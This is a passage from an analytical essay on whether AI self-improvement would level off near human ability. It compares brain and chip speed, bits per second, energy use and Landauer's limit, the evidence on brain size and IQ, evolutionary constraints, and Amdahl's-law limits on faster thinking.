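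However, switching a million times faster does not mean thinking a million times faster. Cannell objects that a machine doing one operation at a time would waste nearly all of a modern chip's circuitry, and that in practice computation is efficient only in parallel because of physics. Memory access also limits speed. By Cannell's figures, a high-end AI chip holds about 100 gigabytes and performs 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, but makes only about 10^12 memory accesses per second. If each access fetches one byte, the chip needs a tenth of a second to read its whole memory. A neural network that filled the memory and used every connection at every step could take only ten steps per second, even though the chip's clock ticks billions of times per second.

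Engineers can get around this by spreading the network over more chips, using faster memory, or designing networks that use only some of their connections at each step, though each approach has drawbacks. The signalling speeds therefore show that physics allows thought to run faster than it does in humans, but not how much of the millionfold difference a real system could use.

### Information

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They take a task, count the different actions a person could have chosen that would affect the result, and convert that count into bits per second. An advanced typist, for example, makes about 10 keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per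 second. Small differences in how hard the typist strikes a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

| Task | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting to one of several lamps | 5 | Reaction time rises in proportion to the bits in the choice |
| Memorising binary digits | 5 | 1,467 digits in five minutes |
| Typing English | 10 | 10 keystrokes per second at one bit each |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
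| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Letters taken in per second, at one bit each |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | Information density multiplied by speaking rate |

The higher figures are less certain. Zheng and Meister note that the figure for speech includes much of the redundancy of language, so the true rate is lower. They consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the usual range as 5 to 20 bits per second.

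People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded spend about as long studying it beforehand as turning it, so finger speed does not seem to be the main limit.

Parts of the nervous system transmit information much faster than a whole person does. A colour-sensing cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. A neuron in the cortex conveys about two bits per spike, so at a few spikes per second it matches the output of the whole person. *The restless brain*, a 2015 review, describes a similar reduction, from 10 billion bits per second at the retina to 10,000 arriving in the visual cortex, and cites estimates of 100 or fewer for conscious awareness.

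The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a reply entitled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second", which *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites as an example of resistance to the claim. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that just describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, using 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times per second. That figure overestimates the information, because joints move together and are usually close to where they were a tenth of a second earlier. Zheng and Meister avoided the same mistake with typing by not treating every key as equally likely, but their method does exclude a lot of the information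 involved in controlling the body, as the critics say.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, suggests how the two views fit together. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few high-level choices per second, such as which face to turn. Practised movements, reflexes, touch and the mechanics of the cube turn each choice into a complicated action. On this account, 10 bits per second is the rate at which people update their goals and choices. Jiang adds that nobody has ruled out a faster stream of inner thought, since all the measurements come from behaviour.

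Sauerbrei accepted the low rate for conscious tasks, which matter most here because designing an AI system is deliberate work. Zheng and Meister reject the common explanation that deliberate thought is slow because neurons are noisy or because the brain keeps many spare copies of them. A simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of simple decision-making, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. Yet people pursue one line of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one.

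One explanation the paper discusses is that human thought inherited the design of early nervous systems, which steered an animal through the water. An animal is in one place at a time, so it needs only one decision about where to go next. If this explanation is right, the limit comes from ancestry and not from any general requirement of intelligence, which would support premise 2. Zheng and Meister do not consider the question settled, and speculate that the brain may need its billions of neurons to switch quickly between thousands of small tasks.

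Machines are already faster by this measure. At one bit per letter, a language model that writes 20 words per second produces about 100 bits per second, and its operators can run many copies at once.

### Energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) reports that a review by Jamadar's laboratory of brain-scanning studies found that active tasks take only 5% more energy than rest, or about one extra watt.

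In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, Levy and Calvert estimate that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for sending signals over long distances. Even if computation used no energy, the cortex would still need about 97% of that total.

Comparing a brain with a chip also requires knowing how much computing the brain does with its 20 watts. Neurons do not do arithmetic, so Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does. His main method starts with the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between neurons. Somewhere between 10^13 and 10^15 of these signals occur each second, and reproducing the effect of each might take between 1 and 100 operations, which gives a range of 10^13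 to 10^17 operations per second.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and checked this range in other ways, such as comparing the visual cortex with artificial networks that do a similar job. He thought 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He warned that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

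At 10^15 operations per second and 20 watts, a brain does 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. Forethought puts current chips at about 10^13 operations per joule, which would make the brain about five times as efficient. Across Carlsmith's range for the brain's operations per second, the ratio could be from 0.05 to 500, so the comparison doesn't settle whether brains or chips are more efficient.

Forethought's chip figure dates from March 2025 but is still about right. Nvidia rates its B200 chip at roughly 9 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second for 1,000 watts, or 9 × 10^12 per joule. Its newer Rubin chip performs up to 5 × 10^16 per second on around 2,000 watts, or 2.5 × 10^13 per joule. That would reduce the brain's advantage from a factor of five to a factor of two. These are peak rates, and real systems lose some performance to idle circuits and use more energy for cooling.

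Other estimates of the brain's computation are far higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second and judge 2023 chips to be about five orders of magnitude less efficient than brains. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, estimate 6 × 10^18. They simulated networks of up to 15,600 neurons arranged on spheres and extrapolated to the brain's 86 billion. Because they extrapolated so far from a simplified model, their figure is much weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

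Carlsmith's figure estimates how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. It does not measure the brain's activity. If someone wrote a program that did everything a brain does with 10^13 operations per second, the brain would look 100 times less efficient, even though it had not changed.

### Landauer's limit

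Conventional computing requires a minimum amount of energy because it erases bits. An erased bit ends up in the same state whether it was a 0 or a 1 before, so two possible states become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot decrease, so the surroundings must gain the disorder that the bit loses, which they do by absorbing heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

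Forethought uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to estimate how much more energy-efficient chips can become. An operation that combines two eight-bit numbers into one eight-bit result erases eight bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. If each operation erases ten bits, the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times what current chips achieve.

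Chips of the present type would fall far short of Landauer's limit. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that they can improve only by a factor of about 200. Reversible computing, in which a machine avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit.

The limit can also be used to check estimates of the brain's computing power. At 20 watts, the brain could perform at most about 6 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, or 6 × 10^20 operations per second if each operation erases ten bits, as Forethought assumes. The upper end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range is higher, so it could be right only if the operations they count erase fewer than ten bits each.

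How far the brain is from the limit depends on what one counts. *Brain activity and cognition*, a 2015 review, cites measurements by Laughlin and colleagues showing that a blowfly uses about 5 × 10^−14 joules per bit of visual information.

| What is counted | Energy used, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|
| Ma and Guo's simulated brain activity | 1.26 |
| Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second, at ten erasures each | 600,000 |
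| Bits of visual information in a blowfly | 15 million |
| Computation by neurons, according to Levy and Calvert | 100 million |
| Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second of behaviour | 600 billion billion |

The last figure, two joules per bit, is 20 watts divided by 10 bits per second. It is a poor measure of the brain's hardware because it counts all the work behind a decision as waste. But the table shows why people can call the brain either nearly perfect or hopelessly inefficient.

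### Cannell's case that the brain is close to its limits

Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, close to the factor of 600,000 that follows from Carlsmith's estimate. He attributed this to neurons having to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of fibre before it can fire again.

Cannell disagreed in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on LessWrong, and later in *Contra Yudkowsky*. The dispute matters to the argument about self-improvement because if brains are far from physical limits, chips could keep improving long after they match a brain. If brains are already close to those limits, chips will have made most of their possible gains by the time they match one.

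Cannell claims that the brain is near a Pareto frontier, where a design can get better in one respect only by getting worse in another. He does not claim that it has reached Landauer's limit, and he points out that a car is not a bad car just because it is far slower than light. *Brain Efficiency* places the brain on this frontier for speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a post about a contest over the essay, calls these claims "radical".

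Cannell starts from about 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10^−13 joules each. Physicists measure such small energies in electronvolts, and this is about 600,000 of them. A millionfold improvement would leave less than one electronvolt per operation. Cannell considers this too little for a reliable, irreversible operation, for three reasons:

- Thermal noise can flip a bit, so keeping errors rare takes much more energy than Landauer's minimum.
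- A synapse multiplies and adds continuously varying quantities, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a switch.
- Most of the energy goes into moving signals, not into the operations themselves.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a LessWrong post by DaemonicSigil, disputes Cannell's thermodynamics, including the claim that noise raises the energy needed to erase a bit by a factor of about 50. A memory device keeps a bit in place with an energy barrier between its two states, and the barrier must be high enough that heat rarely pushes the bit over it. But a device that raises and lowers the barrier slowly can recover most of the energy, so in principle it can erase a bit very reliably while losing little more than Landauer's minimum. Cannell replied that Landauer's own analysis and several later ones take such errors into account. The factor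 of 50 is plausible for a fast, compact device, but the laws of physics don't require it.

The wiring assumption matters more. Without it, Cannell's arithmetic shows only that a millionfold improvement is too much to expect. If a synaptic operation needed at least 1,000 electronvolts, for example, there would still be room to improve 600-fold. For the brain to be close to the frontier, signalling must unavoidably use a lot of energy. Levy and Calvert's figures partly support this, since signalling in the cortex takes 35 times as much energy as computation. The human brain also has more than 100,000 kilometres of connections, according to *Evolution of the human brain*, a 2014 review.

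However, those energy requirements apply to signalling with ions in salty water. The energy needed to send a bit along a wire would grow with the wire's length if the bit moved in many tiny steps and each step had to overcome thermal noise. Physics does not require signals to travel this way, and light in a good optical fibre loses only about 5% of its energy per kilometre. Cannell accepts that optical connections avoid the loss, but objects that optical computers are enormous. This is a reasonable engineering objection, but it makes the limit a trade-off between energy and size.

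Cannell's weaker claim, that the brain is energy-efficient for its materials, withstands these objections. Nobody has shown how to build a brain that uses a million times less energy without making it slower, larger or more fragile. The stronger claim, that the brain is at a limit set by physics, fails because it depends on treating the energy requirements of particular devices as universal.

Even the stronger claim would not imply that self-improvement would stop near human level. A design on a Pareto frontier can still trade one quality for another, and Cannell himself says that brains made of biological parts sacrifice speed for energy efficiency. That trade suits an animal that has to find its own food, but a machine connected to a power station can use more energy to run faster.

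Suppose that engineers could build hardware one fifth as energy-efficient as the brain, and that its power use rose with the square of its speed. A mind running at human speed would draw about 100 watts, and one running 100 times faster would draw 10,000 times as much, or about one megawatt. A 100-megawatt data centre could run 100 of these faster minds. The square law is only an illustration, and memory or wiring might make power use rise more steeply.

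Cannell's argument about timing is stronger. New AI chips take months or years to design and manufacture, so a self-improving system could not quickly turn better chip designs into more computing power.

### Why these measurements do not cover algorithms

None of these measurements captures how good the brain's methods of thinking are. Operations per second, or per joule, measure how much work is done but not whether it was necessary. For example, a simple way to sort a million names is to compare each name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a better method takes about 20 million. Both could run on the same chip with the same energy efficiency, but the simple method would use about 25,000 times as much energy to produce the same list.

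Cannell lists software efficiency among his measures but says *Brain Efficiency* does not directly address it. A commenter on the essay questioned whether hardware was the right place to start and proposed a model of self-improvement that begins with algorithms as capable as the brain's.

In *Contra Yudkowsky*, Cannell argues that large improvements in software are unlikely. Evolution has explored designs for intelligent circuits for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in several separate lineages. AI researchers then arrived at much the same solution, neural networks that learn by approximate statistical inference. This is some evidence that no completely different method is both far better and easy to find.

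It is weaker evidence that little can be gained within the same family of methods. Evolution could only try designs that neurons could implement, and two searches may arrive at the same solution because it is easy to reach, even if better ones exist. The hundredfold gain in training efficiency in the three years after GPT-2 came entirely from methods in that family.

Bits per second have the same limitation. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys at most five bits by choosing one, whether the player is a beginner or the world champion.

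## Differences among people and species

Human brains all use the same kinds of neurons and run on similar amounts of power, yet people differ a great deal in ability, and species differ far more. Unlike measurements of speed and energy, comparisons among people and species give evidence about how ability changes with brain size, neuron density and genes.

These comparisons matter most for premise 2, that nothing ties the stopping point of self-improvement to human level. Luke Muehlhauser, who later led the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, made a strong version of this claim in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of a 2011 online book. He wrote that human ability is "not a natural plateau" but an accidental marker that reflects such things as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull fits through a primate's birth canal. He added that the gap in intelligence between a village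 idiot and a mouse is far larger than the gap between Einstein and the village idiot. The comparison with a mouse shows that the scale extends a long way below people, but it doesn't show how far the scale extends above them.

Carl, a commenter who answered Caplan on Econlib, argued that extending the existing differences among people would produce a mind well beyond the cleverest person, without any new design. Carl observed that intelligence varies with brain size and with many genetic differences. Ten times as many neurons would be far outside the human range, and nobody carries every gene variant that raises intelligence.

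### Brain volume and IQ

*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples of more than 26,000 people in total who had taken an intelligence test and had a brain scan. Among healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. About 6% of the variation in IQ is therefore associated with brain volume (the square of 0.24).

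The first such study of healthy men, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in just 20 people, and estimates have tended to fall since then. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which studies to include and how to combine them, so Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 combinations of defensible choices. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26.

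A single large study avoids the problem of combining different tests and scanners. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used scans and test scores from 18,426 British adults aged 44 to 81. After adjustment for age and sex, brain volume correlated at 0.276 with general intelligence, the common factor behind scores on different mental tests. A model with several measures of the brain's tissue and wiring did somewhat better than volume alone in older participants, explaining 13.6% of the variation in general intelligence, but it explained only 5.4% in middle-aged ones.

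### Extrapolating to a brain ten times larger

We can use these figures to work through Carl's first example if we assume that a brain with ten times the neurons has ten times the volume. The average brain in the UK Biobank sample had a volume of 1,168 cubic centimetres, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely volumes vary around the average, was 111 cubic centimetres. A brain ten times the average size would therefore be about 95 standard deviations above the average.

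Suppose that IQ rises linearly with brain volume. With a correlation of 0.276, each additional standard deviation of volume goes with 0.276 standard deviations of IQ, or about four points. An increase of 95 standard deviations in volume would then add about 390 points to the average IQ of 100.

| Brain volume, as a multiple of the average | Standard deviations above average | IQ if the correlation is 0.10 | IQ if it is 0.276 | IQ if it is 0.37 |
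|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 102 | 104 | 106 |
| 1.38 | 4 | 106 | 117 | 122 |
| 2 | 11 | 116 | 144 | 158 |
| 10 | 95 | 242 | 492 | 626 |

Only the first two rows are within the range of the data, because Cox and colleagues removed brains more than four standard deviations from the average. The last row is more than 20 times as far from the average as that cutoff. At that distance, using Pietschnig and colleagues' highest estimate instead of their lowest changes the answer by nearly 400 points.

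It is also unclear what an IQ of 492 would mean. IQ scores express how a person ranks among other people, and the top scorer among eight billion would get only about 195. A commenter called Cryptomys asked in the same Econlib thread what an IQ of 500 "would even mean".

Even within the data, brain size correlates only weakly with IQ, so other influences matter a lot. Someone whose brain is 38% larger than average has an expected IQ of 117, which about one person in seven in the general population exceeds. About one in eight people with a brain that size would score below 100. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about John von Neumann, a mathematician whom many contemporaries considered the cleverest person they had met. His brain was apparently less than twice the average size, so something other than size must explain most of his ability.

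However, the weak correlation between brain size and IQ doesn't refute Carl. It describes how much of the existing variation in IQ goes with brain size, which varies little among people, with a standard deviation of less than 10% of the average. A tenfold change in size could matter enormously even though differences of a few per cent explain little.

A bigger problem is the assumption that IQ rises with brain size in a straight line. There is little reason to trust this across a difference of 95 standard deviations, because it already fails across a much smaller one. Men's brains are on average about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's, so the same line would predict a gap of about six IQ points, but studies find little or no difference in average intelligence. The 2021 review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other aspects of the brain's structure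 and connections compensate for the difference in size.

### Genetic evidence

Brain size and IQ might be correlated only because other factors affect both. Yudkowsky mentions childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites as possible examples. However, Lee and Morris (2025) reviewed the genetic evidence and concluded that brain size probably affects intelligence.

Part of the case that brain size affects intelligence comes from comparing siblings. If clever people tended to have children with large-brained people, their descendants would inherit genes for both traits, and the traits would be correlated across the population even if neither affected the other. Within a family, though, chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child gets, so a child who inherits a gene for a larger brain is no more likely than a sibling to inherit an unrelated gene for higher IQ. *The causal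 influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found that the sibling with the larger brain still tended to have the higher IQ.

This leaves other explanations, such as an illness that affected both traits in one sibling. Another test is whether gene variants that enlarge the brain also generally raise IQ, as they should if larger brains raise intelligence. Variants that raise IQ need not enlarge the brain, because they could work in some other way, such as by improving how connections between neurons adapt.

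*Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes shared with intelligence* (Jansen and colleagues, 2020) searched the genomes of 47,316 people for sites associated with brain volume. Lee and Morris report that all 24 top sites affected IQ in the same direction as brain volume. Of the 243 top sites for IQ in another study, only 151 (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction. This asymmetry is expected if brain size is one of several causes of intelligence.

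The pattern has weakened as larger studies have added more sites. Lee and Morris suspect that total volume is a proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, also point towards particular regions. Among 11,289 people, they found that intelligence was most strongly linked to part of the prefrontal cortex, where a larger surface area went with higher intelligence. Their genetic analysis suggested that the link was causal.

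Carl's other example is a person with all the favourable gene variants. How far above average that person would be depends on the number of variants. Intelligence is affected by very many, each with a tiny effect. Suppose for simplicity that 1,000 sites matter equally, and that at each site a helpful and an unhelpful variant are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each site, so the number of helpful variants someone inherits is like the number of heads in 2,000 coin tosses. The average is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. The luckiest of eight billion people would have about 1,140. Someone with all 2,000 would be 45 standard deviations above average.

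This calculation shows how everyone alive could occupy a narrow part of the range that existing human genes allow. But it covers only the genetic part of the differences among people, and it assumes that the effects of the variants keep adding up in combinations that nobody has ever had.

Some variants also have mixed effects. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, an essay on human enhancement, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) describe a variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces childhood diarrhoea and may protect cognitive development. A person with every variant that raised test scores would also have all the side effects of those variants. The side effects might kill a person, but most would have no equivalent in a machine.

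### Neuron counts across species

Across species, brain size is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but cows are not noticeably cleverer, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). Some of the extra tissue serves the larger body, which has more muscle fibres to control and more skin to monitor. In most mammals, larger brains also have larger neurons, which are further apart, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than brain size.

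Primates are an exception. In 2007 the neuroscientist Jon Kaas and colleagues found that most neurons in the primate cortex are barely larger in species with bigger brains. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons, whereas a similar doubling of brain mass in rodents adds only 60% more neurons. The article puts the human brain at 100 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms, though the usual estimate is now 86 billion. A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

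If the rodent rule held over a longer range, a brain ten times as heavy would have fewer than five times as many neurons, and a brain would have to be about 30 times as heavy to have ten times as many. Carl's example therefore depends on how the extra neurons fit together. The neurobiologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke reviewed several traits that might predict intelligence across species, and Roth says that only the number of neurons in the cortex, together with the speed of their activity, correlated tightly with intelligence. Elephants and whales have enormous brains, but their neurons are widely spaced and signals take longer to travel between them.

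People have brains about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better mental algorithms. He argues that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain were enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much faster than they did.

He also argues from the brain's energy use. As our ancestors' brains became more efficient, they could have shrunk and done the same thinking with less food. They grew instead, which suggests that extra brain tissue still improved thinking and that better thinking still helped people survive and reproduce. This counts against the "intelligence fizzle", in which each gain multiplies the hardware needed. Between early human ancestors and modern people, the brain grew a few times larger, not a hundred times, and its algorithms improved.

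### Whether evolution had already met diminishing returns

But brains eventually stopped growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains. A sceptic can take this as a sign that more intelligence was no longer worth having. NZ, another commenter in the Econlib thread, argued that average intelligence is evidently the best level for the human environment, and that a longer working memory would be as much of a hindrance as a shorter one.

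The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig developed this idea in a 2011 paper, *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* They argued that mental abilities involve trade-offs, so more of one is not always better. For example, stimulants can help people who have trouble paying attention but can make people who already concentrate well perform worse. Someone who focuses very closely on one thing may also miss something else important.

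Trade-offs like this don't depend on food or skull size, so they could affect machines too. But they concern the best balance within a given capacity. A mind with more capacity might be able to concentrate on one thing while watching for others, and a machine's designers can choose a different balance for a different task.

The main weakness of the sceptical reading is that natural selection favours larger brains only if they improve thinking and better thinking leads to more surviving children. Brain growth could have stopped because being cleverer no longer led to enough extra children, even if larger brains would still have made people much cleverer. The end of brain growth is therefore only weak evidence that intelligence had become hard to increase.

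### The costs of a larger brain

There is also direct evidence that the drawbacks of larger brains increase with size. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies how neurons encode information, told Scientific American that adding brain cells "very likely" brings diminishing returns. The most obvious drawback is energy use. The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body consumes at rest, and about 65% in newborns.

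Wiring also uses more energy in a larger brain. Signals have further to go, and the main ways to speed them up are to insulate the fibres or thicken them. Doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster. To keep the same delay over twice the distance, a fibre would need to be about four times as wide. Because it would also be twice as long, it would use about eight times as much energy.

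Brains avoid much of this wiring problem by grouping neurons into modules with many connections inside them and few between them. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, thinks much of the specialisation in large brains is a response to the problem and not a sign of greater intelligence. But having fewer long connections has a drawback too. A 2009 brain-scanning study led by Martijn van den Heuvel found that people with more direct links between brain areas tended to have higher IQs.

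Making neurons smaller would bring them closer together, but they can't get much smaller. Neurons produce their signals with ion channels, tiny protein valves that heat can open by accident. A thin fibre has few of these valves, so one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that fibres become too noisy to signal reliably at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already produce about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

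Muehlhauser's other example, the birth canal, is more disputed. On the traditional account, walking upright keeps the pelvis narrow, which limits the size of a baby's head. Yudkowsky doubts that this limit was strict, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth. The brain also more than triples in size after birth, so the pelvis doesn't directly limit adult brain size. The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the length of pregnancy depends mainly on how much energy a mother can supply to the fetus, rather than on the width of her pelvis.

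If these critics are right, Muehlhauser chose a poor example, but his conclusion is not much weaker, because a limit on the energy a mother can supply is as specific to biology as a limit on the width of her pelvis.

### Which limits an engineer can escape

Bostrom and Sandberg propose a test for claims that people can improve on nature. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? Without a good answer, the supposed improvement probably has a hidden cost. They give three kinds of good answer:

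- **Changed trade-offs.** Conditions have changed since the trait evolved, so a different balance of costs and benefits is now better.
- **Different goals.** People want something other than the largest possible number of descendants.
- **Limits on what evolution can do.** Engineers have materials or methods that evolution lacked, or can make several changes at once where evolution would have needed every intermediate step to be useful.

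The test was designed for drugs and genetic changes to human bodies, but it can also be used to ask which limits on brains would apply to machines.

The trade-off that limited the brain's energy use has changed. Our ancestors often went hungry, so a brain that used twice as much energy would have had to help them get enough extra food to make up for it. People in rich countries can now eat more at little cost, and a data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain. A machine's owners still have to pay for electricity, but they have no particular reason to stop at the brain's 20 watts.

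Skull size is another limit on human brains that would not apply to a machine. Bostrom and Sandberg note that caesarean sections have partly removed the limit that birth places on the size of a baby's head. Muehlhauser pointed out that an AI could be as large as a building or a city.

Signals travel slowly in brains because evolution lacked the materials for faster wiring. Some bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, but no organism can join them into a continuous wire, and Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that evolution could have produced fast silicon chips. A fast nerve fibre takes 1.5 milliseconds to carry a signal across a 15-centimetre brain. In that time, a signal in a wire travels about 225 kilometres, so a machine that wide could think at human speed with no more end-to-end delay than a brain has. If it thought 100 times faster, the delay would have to be 100 times shorter,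 which would limit the machine's width to a little over two kilometres, still larger than most data centres.

Bostrom and Sandberg say only that passing the test removes one reason to expect a change to fail; it does not prove that the change will work. The updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), adds that assuming we can do better than evolution becomes more reasonable as technology advances.

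Some of the brain's problems apply to any large network. Signals take time to travel, and small components are vulnerable to noise. According to Scientific American, the behaviour of a sufficiently small transistor can depend on the presence or absence of a single atom. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of parts. A network with ten times as many units needs about 100 times as many links to connect every unit to every other, so engineered networks, like brains, need to group units into modules and limit the links between them.

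None of this puts a barrier at the size of a human brain. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects each further investment to be less worthwhile than the last. How quickly the returns diminish depends on the materials and the design. Primates could add neurons with much less added weight than rodents could because primate neurons stayed small, and a system that used wires could grow much larger before signal delay limited it.

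The comparisons are less useful for judging Good's worry that a very large network might become impossible to organise. Elephants and whales have large, working brains, but their neurons are widely spaced and their connections are slow. No animal has a tightly packed primate brain many times larger than ours, so we have no direct biological test of whether such a brain would be much cleverer or would use most of its extra capacity to coordinate itself.

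## Experiments and thought experiments on running faster

Running 100 times faster is the simpler of the two changes in jsalvatier's comment, because a faster mind could work as before and take each step sooner, while a larger brain needs new wiring. Nobody can speed up a person's thinking, so the evidence comes from thought experiments, arithmetic about research projects, and tests that give AI systems more time or run more copies of them.

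### Speed, copies and better thinking

Someone with 100 times as much computing power could run one mind 100 times faster, run 100 copies of it at the original speed, or run a single mind that thinks better, and these options are not interchangeable.

In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) models a task as a network of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps that take a day each, and the longest chain of dependent steps has 50. One worker needs 1,000 days. Adding copies of that worker can't reduce the time below 50 days, because the steps in the chain must be done one after another. A single worker who is 100 times faster finishes the project in 10 days.

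A fast mind can also do the work of 100 slower ones by doing their tasks one after another, if it can keep track of them all. Copies have the advantage that they can try different approaches, and one may find an idea that the others miss.

Neither change makes any single step better. In 1999 a team of more than 50,000 weaker players, voting on each move over the internet, played Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion. The game was close, but the team lost.

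### Chiang's locked room

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that speed would achieve much. In his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won’t Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), he imagines an AI program that is as capable as an average human programmer and runs 100 times faster for a year. He compares this to locking an average person in a room for 100 years with only one programming task to do.

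He sets aside the boredom and asks what the prisoner would produce. At a thousand lines of working code a day, which is very fast, the prisoner could almost write Windows XP, reportedly 45 million lines, in a century. But building a more intelligent AI takes a research breakthrough, and an average programmer might never make one, however long they had.

The usual reply is that no company would run its AI this way. It would run many copies, let them share results, and give them tools such as a library and computers for experiments. Chiang partly agrees. He thinks a person working alone is unlikely to make one breakthrough after another, and that any field does better with many people in it. A company whose software could match a great researcher would also have no reason to speed up an average programmer. Alan Turing made several breakthroughs in a career of less than 20 years, and a hundred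 years of his work would be worth far more than Windows XP.

The locked room is still a good argument against relying on speed alone, because extra time helps a mind that could eventually solve the problem but does little for one that lacks the necessary ideas.

Yudkowsky uses a similar thought experiment to argue the opposite in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He imagines minds that run a million times faster than human minds and so do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He asks whether they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of computer chips, simply because human engineers did.

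The two examples lead to different conclusions partly because Chiang speeds up one isolated person, while Yudkowsky speeds up an entire intellectual tradition. Yudkowsky's example makes it hard to believe that progress would continue at its old pace. But it doesn't show how much faster progress would be, because chip factories wouldn't speed up along with the engineers.

### How waiting limits the gain

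Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The researchers spend 70 of them thinking and writing code, and 30 waiting for experiments that take the same time however fast anyone thinks. If the researchers think and write code 100 times faster, the 70 days shrink to 0.7 and the project takes 30.7 days, so research is only about 3.3 times faster.

Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. Students on a Stanford computing course derived it by splitting a program's running time into a part that speeds up and a part that doesn't. If s is the share of time that can't speed up, and everything else becomes P times faster, the overall gain is

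1 / (s + (1 − s)/P)

| Share of time spent waiting | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | Gain if thinking is 100 times faster | Gain if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If waiting takes up 30% of the original time, the first tenfold increase in thinking speed provides most of the benefit, and the next adds little. A mind that thinks 100 times faster finishes the work at least 50 times faster only if waiting takes up no more than about 1% of the original time. Waiting also sets a minimum for the generation time that Ord describes.

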